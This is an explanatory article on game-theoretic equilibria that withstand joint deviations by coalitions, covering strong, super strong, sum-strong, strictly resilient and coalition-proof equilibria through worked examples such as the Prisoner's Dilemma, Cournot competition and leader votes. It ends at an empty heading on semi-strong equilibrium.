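# Strong and coalition-resilient Nash equilibria

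## Nash equilibrium and the problem of joint deviations

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on both her own choice and the choices of others. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no participant can do better by changing her own behaviour while everyone else's stays the same. This definition doesn't consider groups, so two firms or two suspects may have no reason to change their behaviour alone but a strong reason to change it together. Strong equilibria and their relatives are outcomes that also withstand these joint changes. They are much rarer than Nash equilibria, and much of the theory is about identifying the kinds of game that have them.

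Nash deliberately left coalitions out of his theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, had built their theory of many-player games on the coalitions that players might form. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) based his own theory on "the absence of coalitions" and assumed that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others.

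### Games, strategies and equilibrium

A game in normal form (also called strategic form) consists of a set of players $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ and, for each player $i$, a set of actions $A_i$ and a payoff function $u_i$ that assigns a number to every combination of actions. Players choose without seeing each other's choices, and each prefers a higher payoff. A combination $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, with one action for each player, is called a strategy profile or an outcome.

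An action chosen with certainty is a pure strategy. A player may also randomise, and a mixed strategy $x_i$ is a probability distribution over her actions. Since the players randomise independently, the payoff from a mixed profile $x$ is the expected value

$$u_i(x) = \sum_{a} u_i(a)\, x_1(a_1) \cdots x_n(a_n).$$

Write $(y_i, x_{-i})$ for the profile in which player $i$ switches to $y_i$ and all the others keep to $x$. A profile $x^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every strategy $y_i$ open to her,

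$$u_i(x^*) \ge u_i(y_i, x^*_{-i}).$$

The inequality is weak, so a strategy profile can be an equilibrium even if a player is indifferent between staying and switching. It is enough to check switches to pure strategies, because the expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of its pure strategies and cannot exceed the highest of them.

Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. Nash proved this in under two pages in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). His 1951 proof is more instructive here because it visibly uses only single-player moves. Nash starts with any mixed profile and computes what each player would gain by switching alone to each of her pure strategies, counting a loss as zero. He then adds these gains to her current probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. This rule is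 a continuous map from the set of mixed profiles to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some profile unchanged. At that profile all the gains must be zero. Each player is using at least one pure strategy that yields no more than her current expected payoff, so its gain is zero, and a positive gain on any other strategy would have reduced its probability. No player can gain alone, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. The proof does not consider what two players could gain together, and the theorem gives no information about it.

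### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard illustration of the gap is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version in Fligler's *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026), two suspects each serve one year if neither confesses and five years if both do. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten years. Staying silent means cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing means defecting. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whatever the size of the payoffs, as long as each player does best by defecting alone, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone.

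Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, use these numbers, with player 1's payoff first. (They label the cooperative action "Confess", the reverse of Fligler's story.)

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability $p$. Player 1 then expects $0.6p$ from cooperating and $p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.8p$ from defecting. The difference, $0.2 + 0.2p$, is positive for every $p$, so player 1 does better by defecting against any strategy, pure or mixed. The same holds for player 2, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

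Yet if both players switch to cooperation at once, each goes from 0.2 to 0.6, so the equilibrium does not withstand a joint deviation. Mutual cooperation is not stable either, because each player can raise their payoff from 0.6 to 1 by defecting alone. Liu and colleagues conclude that no outcome of this game withstands both individual and joint deviations. One can object that the joint deviation is not very credible, because each player has a reason to break the agreement as soon as they have made it. This objection has led to a separate literature on which group deviations should count.

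Joint deviations eliminate the only equilibrium in the dilemma, but some games still have one when players can deviate together. *Existence of Multilateral Nash Equilibria for Families of Games* (Blagojević and Schütte, 2026) describes two friends who must each choose between camping and an amusement park. Each gets 3 if they camp together, 5 if they go to the park together, and 0 if they split up. Camping together and going to the park together are both Nash equilibria, since a friend who switches alone drops to 0. If the friends can switch together, camping is no longer an equilibrium, because both gain by moving to the park. Going to the park remains one, because neither friend can get more than 5 from any outcome.

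### Coalitions and Pareto efficiency

A coalition is any non-empty set $S$ of players who change their strategies together while everyone else's stay fixed. If the current profile is $a$ and the members of $S$ switch to the actions $b_S = (b_i)_{i \in S}$, the new profile is $(b_S, a_{-S})$, and member $i$'s gain is

$$u_i(b_S, a_{-S}) - u_i(a).$$

A single player is a coalition of size one, so Nash's inequality covers $n$ of the $2^n - 1$ possible coalitions. With ten players, that is 10 out of 1,023, and allowing pairs brings the number to 55. Definitions differ on whether a deviation counts only when every member of the coalition gains, also when one member gains and none loses, or even when one gains at a partner's expense.

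Pareto efficiency is the usual term for an outcome that a group cannot jointly improve on, and it has a weak and a strict form. One outcome weakly dominates another if it gives nobody less and at least one person more. It strictly dominates if it gives everybody more. Braggion, Gatti and colleagues (2015), in *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies*, call an outcome strictly Pareto efficient if nothing weakly dominates it, and weakly Pareto efficient if nothing strictly dominates it. Strict efficiency is therefore harder to satisfy. If the only possible payoffs were (3, 3) and (3, 4), the outcome paying (3, 3) would be weakly but not strictly efficient. Fligler, who allows players to pay one another, uses an even stronger condition, under which an efficient outcome must have the largest total payoff.

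In the Prisoner's Dilemma three of the four outcomes in the table are strictly efficient. The exception is mutual defection, the only equilibrium.

Braggion and colleagues apply the same idea to each coalition $S$ separately. They hold the strategies of the players outside $S$ fixed and ask whether the members of $S$ could change their own strategies to reach an outcome that dominates their current one. For a coalition of one, weak and strict efficiency are the same condition, which is Nash's inequality. A Nash equilibrium is therefore exactly a profile that is efficient for each player separately. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium meets this condition but is not efficient for the two players together.

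The converse also fails, since an outcome can be efficient for all the players together and still be vulnerable to a joint deviation by a smaller group. In a game from Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, each of $n$ players picks 0 or 1. If everyone picks 0, everyone gets 1. If exactly two players pick 1, those two get 2 and the rest get 0. Otherwise everyone gets 0. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a lone deviator drops from 1 to 0, but any pair can double its payoff by switching to 1. With three or more players, the equilibrium is also efficient among pure outcomes, because no other pure outcome gives one player more without giving another less. The pair's gain is not obviously a good thing, because the other players are left with nothing and, with five players, the total payoff falls from 5 to 4. In the dilemma, by contrast, the pair's deviation improves on a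 bad equilibrium.

### Potential functions

Some games have a property that makes pure equilibria easy to find. A potential function is one function $P$ of the whole outcome that changes in step with the payoff of any player who deviates alone. In the exact version the two changes are equal,

$$P(b_i, a_{-i}) - P(a) = u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a),$$

and in the ordinal version a lone move raises $P$ exactly when it raises the mover's payoff. A maximum of $P$ is always a pure Nash equilibrium, as Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, states in a set of lecture slides. The argument takes three lines:

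1. Let $a^*$ be an outcome at which $P$ is largest.
2. Then $P(b_i, a^*_{-i}) \le P(a^*)$ for every player $i$ and every action $b_i$.
3. A lone move that does not raise $P$ does not raise the mover's payoff, so $u_i(b_i, a^*_{-i}) \le u_i(a^*)$, which is Nash's inequality.

A finite game has finitely many pure outcomes, so the potential $P$ has a maximum, and any outcome that attains it is an equilibrium without randomising. Nash's theorem guarantees only an equilibrium that may require randomising. Players can also reach a pure equilibrium by taking turns making moves that profit them. Each move raises $P$, so in a finite game the process must stop, and it can only stop at an equilibrium.

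The argument does not cover coalitions, because step 3 relies on a link between $P$ and payoffs that holds only when a single player deviates. The Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, has an exact potential $P$ that equals 0 at mutual cooperation, 0.4 when one player defects, and 0.6 at mutual defection. $P$ is highest at mutual defection, which is the Nash equilibrium, but if both players switch to cooperation, each gains 0.4 while $P$ falls from 0.6 to 0.

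That switch consists of two single moves. When player 1 starts to cooperate, she loses 0.2 and player 2 gains 0.8. When player 2 follows, he loses 0.4 and player 1 gains 0.6. The potential adds up only the movers' own changes, −0.2 and −0.4, and omits the benefit each gives the other. The two friends planning a trip do not have this problem because they always receive the same payoff. That common payoff is itself a potential, so any joint move that helps them must raise it. For games between these extremes, extending the argument to coalitions requires extra structure, which some congestion and scheduling games have.

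### Players on a graph

Many of the games in this literature take place on a graph, which consists of nodes, usually the players, and links (or edges), each joining two nodes. Two nodes joined by a link are neighbours, and a node's degree is the number of its links. A path is a sequence of connecting links that doesn't repeat a node. A cycle is a sequence of connecting links that returns to its starting node without repeating a link or any other node. A graph is connected if there is a path between any two nodes, and a tree is a connected graph without cycles. A complete graph with $n$ nodes has a link between every pair of nodes, so it has $n(n-1)/2$ links.

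The graph can be a fixed part of the rules, in which case it typically determines whose actions affect whose payoff, or it can be part of the outcome, with the players choosing their links. *Nash Equilibria on (Un)Stable Networks* (Badev, 2019) studies an example of the second kind, in which students decide whether to smoke and whom to befriend. Student $i$'s behaviour $a_i$ is 1 if she smokes and 0 if not, and $g_{ij} = g_{ji} = 1$ means that $i$ and $j$ are friends. Each student decides alone whether to smoke, but a friendship requires the consent of both students.

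A deviation can be large because many players move together or, in this setting, because a single player changes many of her links at once. In a school of ten, a student has nine possible friendships and therefore 512 possible sets of friends. She also chooses whether to smoke, which brings her options to 1,024. In a school of a hundred, she has about $10^{30}$ options. Badev takes this as a reason to consider only moves that alter a few links.

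Even without a coalition, an outcome that is stable when a player can cut only one link may be unstable when she can cut two. Suppose she pays 2 for each of two links, which are worth 3 to her together and nothing separately. Her payoff is −1. Cutting one link would lower it to −2, but cutting both would raise it to 0.

The limit on how many players move is easy to confuse with the limit on how many links change, because authors write $k$ for both. Badev calls his adjustment process a "k-player" dynamic, although only one student decides at each step. She reconsiders her own behaviour and her links with $k-1$ others, who can only consent or refuse.

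Robert Aumann gave the first formal answer to the question of how many players may change strategies together. His *Acceptable points in general cooperative n-person games* (1959) allowed any number. According to the restatement in his *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960), a profile is a strong equilibrium point if no coalition's members can all increase their payoffs by changing strategies while the remaining players keep theirs.

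Aumann intended strong equilibrium for infinitely repeated games in which each player's payoff is the long-run average. He called an outcome of the single game acceptable if, for every coalition, the players outside it can prevent its members from all getting more than that outcome gives them. His main theorem of 1959 shows that the payoffs of acceptable outcomes are exactly those of strong equilibria in the infinitely repeated game. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is acceptable. A player who tries for more than 0.6 gets at most 0.2 if the other defects, and the two cannot both exceed 0.6 because their payoffs never sum to more than 1.2. The infinitely repeated dilemma therefore has a strong equilibrium that gives each player 0.6, although the single game has none.

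## Strong, k-strong and strictly k-resilient equilibria

In Aumann's strong equilibrium, no coalition of any size can deviate in a way that makes every member better off. Later definitions relax this requirement by considering only coalitions of at most $k$ players, since large groups are hard to organise. Some of them are also stricter in that they rule out deviations that benefit only some members of the coalition.

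Two definitions mark the ends of this range. A profile $a$ is a k-strong equilibrium if no coalition $S$ of at most $k$ players has a joint deviation $b_S$ such that

$$u_i(b_S, a_{-S}) > u_i(a) \quad \text{for every } i \in S.$$

It is a strictly k-resilient equilibrium if no such coalition has a joint deviation such that

$$u_i(b_S, a_{-S}) > u_i(a) \quad \text{for at least one } i \in S.$$

Under the first definition, a deviation counts only if every member gains. Under the second, it counts if at least one member gains, even if all the others lose. With $k = 1$ both definitions reduce to Nash's inequality, and with $k = n$ the first is Aumann's original condition.

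A profile is strictly $k$-resilient exactly when no player can raise her own payoff by choosing her own actions and those of any $k-1$ others, even if this lowers the others' payoffs. When $k = n$, she can choose everyone's actions, so every player must already have the highest payoff she gets anywhere in the game. This is true of the two friends at the amusement park, but most games have no outcome that is everyone's favourite.

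Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, wanted the strict condition to cover coalitions that one player effectively controls. A player might hijack several nodes of a network, threaten the other players, or gain enough to promise them payment. They accept that one could include threats and payments in the payoffs instead, but find it more convenient to strengthen the equilibrium condition. Brenguier (2013), in *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games*, gives the example of one person who runs a laptop and a phone that a network treats as separate users. The strict condition suits the hijacker, because she doesn't care what the hijacked nodes lose. The owner of the laptop and phone presumably cares about both, so their total payoff is a better test for him.

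### Super strong and sum-strong equilibria

Two further conditions lie between these ends. In a super strong equilibrium, no coalition can deviate so that at least one member gains and none loses. In a sum-strong equilibrium, no coalition can raise its members' total payoff by deviating. Each condition has a version for coalitions of at most $k$ players. In the Pareto terms of Braggion and colleagues, for every coalition, a strong equilibrium is weakly efficient and a super strong equilibrium is strictly efficient.

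The four conditions form a chain. Take any coalition and any deviation:

1. If every member gains, then at least one gains and none loses.
2. If at least one gains and none loses, the total rises.
3. If the total rises, at least one member gains.

So a deviation that breaks the strong condition also breaks the other three, and for every $k$

$$\text{strictly resilient} \Rightarrow \text{sum-strong} \Rightarrow \text{super strong} \Rightarrow \text{strong}.$$

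None of these arrows can be reversed when $k$ is at least 2. Suppose player 1 chooses between L and R while player 2 has only one action, and L gives payoffs (3, 3). The table gives three possible payoffs for R. In each case L is a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 never gains by switching to R and player 2 has no other action.

| R pays | Gains from moving to R | Conditions that L fails at k = 2 |
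|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0, +1 | super strong, sum-strong, strictly resilient |
| (2, 5) | −1, +2 | sum-strong, strictly resilient |
| (1, 4) | −2, +1 | strictly resilient |

Liu and colleagues put the strong, super strong and sum-strong conditions into one formula. They compute a number from the coalition members' gains and require it to be at most zero for every permitted coalition and deviation. For the strong condition, the number is the smallest gain. For the sum-strong condition, it is the average gain, which has the same sign as the total. For the super strong condition, they scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so that no gain exceeds 1, and use the largest gain, subtracting 1 if any member loses. One loser is therefore enough to make the number zero or below. Without that subtraction, the formula gives the strict condition.

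Some of these distinctions disappear in certain games. Hoefer (2010), in *Strategic Cooperation in Cost Sharing Games*, studies players who each need certain resources, such as links to a common server, and choose how much to contribute to the price of each one. In these games every strong equilibrium is also sum-strong, because whenever a coalition can reduce its total payment, it can divide the new total so that every member who was paying now pays less. Suppose two players pay 6 and 2, and a cheaper plan would meet both their needs for 4 in total but charge them 1 and 3. The second player would lose under this plan, but if the two buy the same resources and split the 4 in the old proportions, they pay 3 and 1 and both gain.

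Free division of costs makes the sum-strong condition as easy to meet as the strong one, but it makes the strict condition nearly impossible to meet. With at least two players, no outcome in which somebody pays something is strictly 2-resilient, because another player could take over that player's payments, which would help one and hurt the other.

### What changes as k rises

Raising $k$ adds coalitions to check and removes none, so every $(k+1)$-strong profile is also $k$-strong. The same holds for the other three conditions.

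*Stability Scores* (Feldman, Meir and Tennenholtz, 2011) describes three Nash equilibria of one game that withstand coalitions of very different sizes. Each of six players picks one of four identical resources, then picks again in a second round. A player's cost in each round is the number of players on her resource. In all three equilibria, players 1 and 2 share a resource in the first round, players 3 and 4 share another, and players 5 and 6 are each alone. The equilibria differ only in the second round.

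| Sharing in the second round | Smallest coalition in which everyone gains |
|---|---|
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | players 1 and 2 |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | players 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| 1 with 5, 2 with 6 | none |

In the first equilibrium, players 1 and 2 each have a cost of 4. If player 1 joins player 5 in the first round and player 2 joins player 5 in the second, players 1 and 2 each have one round alone and a cost of 3. In the second equilibrium, the first four players can all lower their costs by a similar joint deviation, but no three of them can. A player needs a round alone to get a cost below 4. If one of the four doesn't deviate, each round has only one resource that is free of players outside the coalition, so at most two of the other three can have a round alone. Players 5 and 6 cannot gain from joining a coalition because they already have the minimum cost. The second equilibrium is therefore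 3-strong but not 4-strong. The third is k-strong for every k.

None of the three is even 2-super-strong. In the first round, player 1 can move to player 5's resource, which keeps her own cost at 2 and lowers player 2's from 2 to 1. Games with shared resources offer many such chances to help another player at no loss to oneself, which is why Feldman and colleagues find that super strong equilibria rarely exist even where strong ones do. They suggest counting the coalitions of each size that can deviate and ranking equilibria by these counts, starting with the smallest coalitions.

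An outcome can even be strictly $(n-1)$-resilient without being strictly $n$-resilient. In a game from Blagojević and Schütte, each of $n-1$ witnesses picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives it as a payoff. A suspect also picks a number, and receives it if it and the highest of the witnesses' numbers add up to less than 1, and nothing otherwise. When all the witnesses pick 1, they have their highest possible payoff and the suspect has 0. A coalition that leaves out even one witness cannot help him, because her 1 is enough to keep him at 0, so the outcome is strictly $(n-1)$-resilient. It is not strictly $n$-resilient, because in a coalition of all $n$ players the witnesses can lower their numbers so that the suspect gains. It is still $k$-strong for every $k$, since the witnesses never gain.

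Authors also disagree on whether $k$ is a maximum or an exact size. Brenguier considers only coalitions of exactly $k$ players, as do Blagojević and Schütte. The choice makes no difference for the strict condition, because a smaller coalition that can benefit one of its members can add players who keep their old strategies, and the larger coalition then benefits the same member. It matters for the strong condition, because the added players would also have to gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players cannot both do better than mutual cooperation, yet either gains by defecting alone.

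### The 0/1 game

In Halpern's game, everyone gets a payoff of 1 if all play 0, but any two players can switch to playing 1 and get 2 each, which leaves the others with nothing. Both deviating players gain, so the all-zeros outcome fails all four conditions at $k = 2$.

The outcome to which the pair moves is a strong equilibrium for coalitions of every size. Suppose players 1 and 2 pick 1 and the rest pick 0. Players 1 and 2 each get 2, the highest payoff in the game, so neither will join a coalition whose members must all gain. The others cannot gain without them, because any additional 1 leaves everyone with nothing. The outcome is also super strong, since no one else can gain unless player 1 or 2 loses.

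The other two conditions give different results. With five or more players, a coalition of players 1 and 2 and three others can return to all zeros and raise its total from 4 to 5. No coalition of four or fewer can raise its total, so the outcome is sum-strong up to $k = 4$. It is strictly resilient only up to $k = 1$, because if player 1 switches to 0 and player 3 switches to 1, player 3's payoff rises from 0 to 2. Stability against coalitions is thus a poor guide to fairness, since the outcome in which two players take everything meets Aumann's definition for coalitions of every size, while any two players can gain by jointly deviating from the equal outcome.

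A small change to the payoffs removes this tension. In the game in *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators*, everyone gets 0 if at most one player picks 1. If two or more pick 1, they get 1 each and everyone else gets −1. As before, everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any pair gains by switching to 1. When everyone picks 1, they all get the highest payoff in the game, so the outcome is strictly resilient for coalitions of every size.

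### Electing a leader

Five players vote to elect one of themselves leader. The candidate with the most votes wins, ties go to the lowest-numbered candidate, and each player gets 1 if elected and 0 otherwise. Blagojević and Schütte use this vote, with any odd number of players, to illustrate their equilibria.

Suppose all five vote for player 1. No single player can change the result. The members of a larger coalition can never all gain, because only one of them can win. The unanimous vote is therefore a strong equilibrium in Aumann's sense, for coalitions of every size. By the same argument, every other Nash equilibrium of this vote is also strong.

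The strict condition does distinguish between them. Two defectors leave player 1 with three votes, so the unanimous outcome is strictly 2-resilient. Three defectors are a majority, so if players 3, 4 and 5 all vote for player 3, her payoff rises from 0 to 1 while the other two stay at 0. Nobody in the coalition loses, so this deviation violates the super strong and sum-strong conditions as well as strict 3-resilience.

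An outcome is easier to overturn when the voters are less united. If players 1 to 4 vote for player 1 and player 5 votes for player 4, the outcome is still a Nash equilibrium, since player 4 cannot win by changing only his own vote. With one helper he gets three votes and wins, so the outcome is not strictly 2-resilient. No outcome of this game is strictly 3-resilient, because any three players can elect whichever of them they like. Blagojević and Schütte explain this limit by saying that a majority could not agree on a leader. But disagreement protects the outcome under Aumann's condition, not under theirs, which does not depend on what the helpers want.

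### Cournot competition

In Cournot competition, named after the French economist Augustin Cournot, firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In the two-firm version that Blagojević and Schütte work out, the price is $100 - \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2)$, and the firms' costs are $5x_1$ and $\tfrac12 x_2^2$. Their profits are

$$\theta_1 = 95x_1 - \tfrac12 x_1^2 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2, \qquad \theta_2 = 100x_2 - x_2^2 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2.$$

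Setting the derivative of each firm's profit with respect to its own output to zero gives the best responses $x_1 = 95 - \tfrac12 x_2$ and $x_2 = 50 - \tfrac14 x_1$. They meet only at outputs (80, 30), so this is the only Nash equilibrium. The price there is 45, and the profits are 3200 and 900.

Blagojević and Schütte show that the equilibrium fails against a joint deviation to outputs (95, 0), where firm 1 earns 4512.5 and firm 2 shuts down and earns nothing. This deviation violates the strict condition, and also the sum-strong condition, since total profit rises from 4100 to 4512.5. It does not violate the strong or super strong conditions, because firm 2 would not agree to it without compensation.

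A smaller cut does break them. At outputs (75, 28) firm 1 earns 3262.5 and firm 2 earns 966, so both gain. The derivatives at the equilibrium explain why such a cut exists. A small change in a firm's own output has almost no effect on its profit there, but each unit that firm 2 withholds is worth about 40 to firm 1, and each unit that firm 1 withholds is worth about 15 to firm 2. If firm 1 cuts 5 units and firm 2 cuts 2, the first-order gains are 80 and 75. The second-order losses are 17.5 and 9, which leaves 62.5 and 66. Since (80, 30) is the only Nash equilibrium, the game has no 2-strong equilibrium. (Firm 1 would earn still more by going back up to 81 units, which raises the question of whether such an agreement is self-enforcing.)

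Blagojević and Schütte attribute the failure to opposed interests. This explains why the strict condition fails here, but the strong condition fails because the firms share an interest in a higher price. If one firm's gain were always the other's loss, no joint deviation could help both, and every Nash equilibrium would be 2-strong.

The table gives the largest coalition size at which each of these outcomes meets each condition.

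| Outcome | Strong | Super strong | Sum-strong | Strictly resilient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 game (n ≥ 5), all pick 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0/1 game (n ≥ 5), two pick 1 | n | n | 4 | 1 |
| Five voters, unanimous | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Five voters, four to one as above | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cournot, outputs (80, 30) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Randomising and talking within a coalition

A definition must also specify which joint strategies a coalition can use. For the strict and sum-strong conditions, it is enough to check pure deviations, by the same averaging argument as for Nash equilibrium. Pure deviations are not enough for the strong condition, because a coalition may be able to randomize so that every member gains in expectation even when no pure deviation benefits them all.

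Suppose two players each choose A, B or C. Their payoffs are (2, 2) if both choose C, (5, 1) if both choose A, (1, 5) if both choose B, and (0, 0) if their choices differ. No pure outcome gives both players more than 2. If they toss one coin and both play A on heads and B on tails, each expects 3. If they must randomise independently, their choices differ too often for any pair of mixed strategies to give both more than 2. So (C, C) is a strong equilibrium if coalition members must randomise independently, as in Braggion and colleagues, but not if they can correlate their actions, as in Liu and colleagues.

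Communication matters in a similar way when players have private information. Abraham and colleagues describe a four-player game in which players 1 and 2 each know a private bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Everyone gets 1 if everyone passes. Players 3 and 4 can each instead guess player 1's bit, getting 5 if right and −5 if wrong. Players 1 and 2 each receive player 3's payoff if player 2's bit is 0, and player 4's if it is 1.

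Without communication, a guess is worth 0 on average, so passing is better. If player 1 tells player 3 his bit, her guess is worth 5, and players 1 and 2 get either 5 or 1, which averages 3. (Abraham and colleagues give 2.5, which leaves out the 1 that player 4 earns by passing.) Because a single message benefits all three coalition members, Abraham and colleagues' final definition gives every coalition a private channel.

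### The names

Terminology varies across the literature, most confusingly for "resilient". Abraham and colleagues use "k-resilient" when at least one member of any deviating coalition does not gain, and "strongly k-resilient" when no member gains. They note that their earlier 2006 paper used the stronger condition. Brenguier calls the stronger condition simply "k-resilient".

*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) uses "k-resilience" in both senses. Its abstract says that no member expects to gain, which is the strict condition, but its formal definition requires only that some member does not gain. That definition also reverses the inequality in Abraham and colleagues, using "staying is at least as good" instead of "deviating is better", so "for some" in one paper corresponds to "for all" in the other.

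In *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory*, Kapron and Samieefar (2024) distinguish the two conditions as "t-strong" and "t-resilient", and correctly note that the second implies the first. However, a remark on strong equilibrium treats "some member does not gain" as equivalent to "no member gains". The unanimous vote is a counterexample, since three voters can elect one of themselves but cannot all win.

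| A deviation counts if | Names in use |
|---|---|
| every member gains | k-strong (Braggion and colleagues), r-strong (Feldman and colleagues), t-strong (Kapron and Samieefar), k-resilient (Abraham and colleagues) |
| one gains and none loses | super strong (Hoefer; Feldman and colleagues), strictly strong (Liu and colleagues) |
| the total rises | sum-strong (Hoefer; Liu and colleagues) |
| at least one gains | strongly k-resilient (Abraham and colleagues), k-resilient (Brenguier), t-resilient (Kapron and Samieefar), k-lateral (Blagojević and Schütte) |

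The most recent of these names is "k-lateral". Blagojević and Schütte presented it in February 2026 as one of two "fundamentally new concepts", and they cite neither Aumann's 1959 paper nor the work of Abraham and colleagues. Their formal definition requires that no member of any coalition of $k$ players can gain. By the argument about extra members, this is equivalent to requiring the same for all coalitions of at most $k$ players, so in games without private information the condition is the older strong k-resilience.

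Their introduction describes a condition weaker than their formal definition. For a pair of players, it requires only that one "or" the other fails to gain. Under that reading, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma would be a 2-lateral equilibrium, although either player can gain by defecting alone. They state as evident that every k-lateral equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, but this would then be false. Their deviation to (95, 0) in the Cournot example also works only under the formal definition. Their existence theorem for k-lateral equilibria therefore concerns the most demanding of the four conditions.

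## Which group deviations are credible

The Cournot equilibrium at (80, 30) is not strong, because both firms gain by cutting their outputs to (75, 28). But firm 1 would then break that agreement by raising its output to 81 units. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, consider Aumann's condition too strong because it lets a deviation rule out an outcome even when the deviating players would not stick to it.

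Aumann's condition also allows any group to meet in private and plan a deviation, but doesn't allow a smaller group within it to then meet and revise the plan. If players can talk in private as much as they like, the smaller group should be able to meet too.

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, proposed the standard remedy. In their model, players can discuss strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments, so an agreement lasts only if the players who made it want to keep it. They apply this standard to deviations as well as to the original agreement.

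### Coalition-proof equilibrium

The definition starts with one player and works up to larger games. For an outcome $a$ and a coalition $S$, the reduced game is the game that the members of $S$ play among themselves while everyone else keeps to $a$. Shinohara (2020), in *Coalitional equilibria in non-cooperative games with strategic substitutes*, sets out the steps:

1. In a game with one player, an outcome is coalition-proof if it gives her the highest payoff she can get.
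2. In a game with $n$ players, an outcome $a$ is self-enforcing if, for every coalition $S$ of fewer than $n$ players, the members' part of $a$ is coalition-proof in their reduced game.
3. The outcome is coalition-proof if it is self-enforcing and no other self-enforcing outcome gives every player more.

With two players, the only smaller coalitions are single players, so "self-enforcing" means Nash equilibrium. A coalition-proof equilibrium is then a Nash equilibrium for which no other Nash equilibrium gives both players a higher payoff. Every finite two-player game has one, for example the Nash equilibrium with the largest total payoff. With three players, step 2 also covers each pair, holding the third player's strategy fixed.

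Moreno and Wooders give an equivalent definition in terms of deviations. Any deviation by a single player is credible. A deviation by a larger group is credible if no smaller group within it has a further credible deviation that benefits all the smaller group's members. An outcome is coalition-proof if no coalition has a credible deviation that benefits all its members.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection passes this test, because after a joint switch to cooperation either player would gain by defecting again. The Cournot equilibrium passes for the same reason. The equilibrium in which the two friends go camping still fails, because neither would want to leave the amusement park once there. In Halpern's 0/1 game, everyone picking 0 also fails, because the two players who switch to 1 have no reason to switch back.

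Moreno and Wooders also give a condition that guarantees a coalition-proof equilibrium. Suppose we repeatedly delete every action that is worse than some other action whatever the other players do, until no such actions remain. If one of the remaining outcomes gives every player at least as much as any other remaining outcome, it is coalition-proof. No credible group deviation can use a deleted action, because the member using it would do better by switching to another action on her own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection remains, so it is coalition-proof.

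In some games, the credibility test rules out every group deviation. Shinohara studies games in which each player picks a number, a player's best response falls (or stays the same) when the others pick higher numbers, and higher numbers from the others always push her payoff in the same direction. Cournot competition is one example, and private contributions to a public good are another. He recounts a result from earlier work with Quartieri that every pure Nash equilibrium of such a game is coalition-proof. For Cournot competition the argument is short:

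1. Suppose some firms move from a Nash equilibrium to new outputs at which each of them is again producing its best response, and each earns more.
2. A firm that was already producing its best response can earn more only if the other firms' total output has fallen.
3. When the others produce less, the firm's best response is to produce at least as much as before.
4. So none of the deviating firms has cut its output, which contradicts step 2.

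Coalition-proofness therefore does not help us choose among several equilibria of such a game. Shinohara also considers a weaker test, under which a deviation is credible unless some member would rather return to her old strategy. The Cournot firms' agreement fails even this test, because firm 1 earns 3280 by returning to 80 units but 3262.5 by staying at 75. He doubts that tests weaker than Nash stability within the group describe how coalitions naturally behave.

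### A vote on five coins

With three players, a coalition-proof equilibrium may not exist. Liu and colleagues describe a game, adapted from Bernheim and colleagues, in which three players divide five coins. Each player votes for a ranking of all three. If at least two votes agree, the player at the top of that ranking gets three coins, the next gets two and the last gets none. If all three votes differ, nobody gets anything.

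Suppose the players do not randomise. Then in any equilibrium two votes agree. If all three votes differed, a player could gain by copying somebody else's vote unless both of the others had ranked her last. This cannot be true of all three players, since each vote ranks only one player last. Number the players so that player 1 gets 3 coins, player 2 gets 2 and player 3 gets nothing.

Players 2 and 3 can now both vote for the ranking 2, 3, 1, which gives them 3 and 2 coins. Player 2 cannot get more than 3, so she will not deviate further. Player 3 could do better only by copying player 1's vote, and only if that vote put him first. But then he would also have gained by copying it in the original outcome, so that outcome would not have been an equilibrium. The deviation is therefore credible, and the same argument rules out every other equilibrium in fixed votes.

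Liu and colleagues extend the claim to random votes, but their proof is complete only for fixed votes. It assumes that if player 3 abandons player 2, player 3 gets coins only when his vote matches player 1's, when in fact he also gets 2 coins whenever player 1 votes the same way as player 2.

Player 1, who now has nothing, could break the pact between players 2 and 3 by offering player 3 the top place in a new ranking, which would raise him from 2 coins to 3. The definition excludes this offer because only members of the deviating group may revise its plan, and they cannot bring in an outsider. *The strategy of conflict and cooperation* (Ismail, 2018) drops this restriction. In its "cooperative equilibrium system", the remaining players may regroup and change their strategies in response to a deviation.

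### Semi-strong equilibrium

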